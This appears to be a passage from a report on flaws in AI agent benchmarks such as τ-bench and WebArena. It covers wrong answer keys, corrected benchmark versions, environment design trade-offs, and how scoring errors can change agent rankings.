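- In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks relied on live websites that had since changed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 points, which is the full share of broken tasks and so assumes that the agent would have completed all 13.

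### Corrected versions

τ-bench had many wrong answer keys as well. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read the records of agents' attempts at the airline tasks. They found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had roughly halved the measured rate at which leading agents completed a task five times out of five.

Princeton University publishes results for 13 agents on the original 50 tasks and on the 26 that remain after removing 24 with known faults. Some of the faulty answer keys required the agent to break the airline's rules, for instance by cancelling a flight that was not eligible for cancellation. Average success is about 44% on *τ-bench (airline, original)* and 62% on *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The gap between the best and worst agents is also wider on the clean subset, at 51 points instead of 37, so the faulty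 tasks had hidden some of the difference between agents.

Sierra, the benchmark's developer, has since corrected the airline, retail and telecom tasks, partly based on an audit by Amazon. The corrected version, τ³-bench, released in March 2026, removes wrong expected actions and ambiguities and tightens the scoring criteria. Running the empty agent on each new version would be an easy way to measure how much of the old weakness remains.

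WebArena also has a corrected version, *WebArena Verified*, which keeps the original websites but revises the instructions, answers and scoring of all 812 tasks. For the one agent with reported results, the new version wrongly rejected about 11% fewer successes than the original. The agent must now state whether it was looking something up, changing something or only opening a page. The original scorer could pass an agent that opened the right page but never reported the figure the user had asked for. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation calls the new scoring "offline" because a program can score the stored network traffic later, but the agent still acts on a working website.

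The correction introduced a new problem for agents that don't click through pages. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes Baya, an agent that calls a website's programming interface directly. Even when Baya creates the forum post that a task requires, the new scorer records a failure because it checks for the request a browser would have sent. The researchers had to go back to checking the website's final state for such tasks.

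### Live websites, hosted copies and generated environments

Benchmark designers can use live websites, run their own copies, or have a model generate all or part of the environment. Each choice makes some errors less likely and others more likely.

| | Live websites | Self-hosted copies | Generated by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is realistic | current designs, pop-ups, bot checks and regional differences | working software and data, but few sites and a stable network | many sites or users at low cost, as accurate as the model that made them |
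| What is repeatable | little, because pages, prices and features change | nearly everything, if the site can be reset and its files stay available | generated code, after a reset; a simulated person may reply differently each time |
| What can go wrong in scoring | outdated answers; no access to the site's database; errors by people or automatic judges | wrong answer keys; rules that reject valid answers or accept empty ones | checks that share the generating model's mistakes; failures caused by the simulated person |

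Hosted copies are the most repeatable of the three, but they can also become unavailable. *Web$hell* (2026) left out 23 of the 812 tasks in WebArena Verified because the benchmark's copy of Wikipedia could no longer be downloaded.

Copies also leave out many of the real web's faults. *WAREX* adds some of these back by simulating network errors, server failures and unexpected pop-ups, which significantly reduced agents' success rates on WebArena and two other benchmarks. *TimeWarp* (2026) rebuilds hosted websites in the styles of several periods, so researchers can test how an agent handles a redesign and still repeat the test exactly. The narrow choice of sites is easier to fix but takes a lot of work. *WebArena-Pro* has 300 tasks on 20 hosted applications, and the best agent tested, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 37.0% of them.

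In VeriEnv, by Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), coding agents generate environments by writing code that clones real websites, and a program checks the clone's database to decide whether a task is complete. This allows precise checks without the risk of real payments or spam. But if a model writes the website, the tasks and the checks, it could build the same misunderstanding into all three, and the checks would then accept results based on that misunderstanding.

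In τ-bench, a model plays the customer. Sierra acknowledges that simulated users are often unpredictable, which makes it hard to tell the agent's mistakes from the simulator's. Even a competent agent may fail if the customer gives the wrong booking number. The telecom tasks in τ²-Bench reduce this risk by restricting the customer to a fixed set of tools and to the information shown on a simulated phone.

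### Whether the errors affect all agents alike

One defence of imperfect benchmarks is that every agent faces the same faults, so the ranking remains correct even if the scores don't. Suppose a scorer rejects a share $f$ of true successes and accepts a share $g$ of true failures. An agent whose true success rate is $p$ then receives the score

$$q = p(1-f) + (1-p)g.$$

If $f$ and $g$ are the same for two agents, the difference between their scores is

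$$q_1 - q_2 = (1-f-g)(p_1 - p_2).$$

As long as $f + g$ is below 1, the better agent still has the higher expected score, but its lead shrinks. With $f = 0.2$ and $g = 0.05$, a true lead of 10 points becomes 7.5, so researchers need more tasks to detect it.

Some results fit this defence. In its main navigation test, NavEval scored all six agents slightly higher than people did but ranked them in the same order. The defence fails when $f$ or $g$ depends on the agent, as happens with the scorers in several widely used benchmarks. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had people judge agents' attempts on existing web benchmarks and compared their verdicts with those of the official rules. The table gives the success rates judged by people, then those from the rules.

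| Agent | WebArena | VisualWebArena | WorkArena++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 55.1% / 30.8% | 28.3% / 23.9% | 18.4% / 8.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% / 25.6% | 35.9% / 17.4% | 18.4% / 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% / 29.5% | 21.7% / 17.4% | 13.8% / 11.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% / 18.4% | not tested | 9.2% / 3.5% |

On WebArena, Claude scored 24 points lower under the rules than under human judgment, and Qwen scored 4 points lower. This reduced Claude's lead over Qwen from 22 points to about one and put Qwen ahead of GPT-4o. On VisualWebArena, GPT-4o was the best agent according to people and Claude according to the rules. On WorkArena++, Qwen moved from third place under human judgment to first under the rules. Both methods were applied to the same agents, but the samples are small. The WorkArena++ figures are consistent with a total of about 87 tasks, of which the rules accepted ten for Qwen and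 seven for Claude. The largest differences held under both methods, with Claude ahead of Llama wherever researchers tested both agents.

People also rejected 21% of the WebArena attempts that the rules had accepted, even though the rules accepted too few overall. These opposite errors help explain why Zhu and colleagues found WebArena's scores too high, while a later audit found them too low.

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 in four settings on a 165-task subset of WebArena. The researchers reviewed the attempts that the scorer had rejected and found 9 to 14 additional successes per setting, many of them correct answers in an unexpected format. They did not review the accepted attempts, so their corrected totals may be too high.

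Scoring errors also made a higher step limit look harmful. With one harness, GPT-5.5 passed 49 tasks when limited to 15 steps and 43 when limited to 25. After the review, the totals were 58 and 57. These runs differed only in the model's step limit, so a scorer's mistakes can affect even two versions of the same agent unequally.

The defence depends on every agent facing the same test, a condition that public leaderboards often don't meet. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) points out that reported scores mix differences between models with differences in harnesses, permitted tools and numbers of retries. Scoring methods can differ too. *Surfer 2* (2025) evaluated its agent on WebArena with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges as one of the criteria, and gave the agent extra instructions for each category of task. Ranking that agent against one scored on WebArena Verified would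 compare the scoring methods as well as the agents, even though the benchmarks have nearly the same name.
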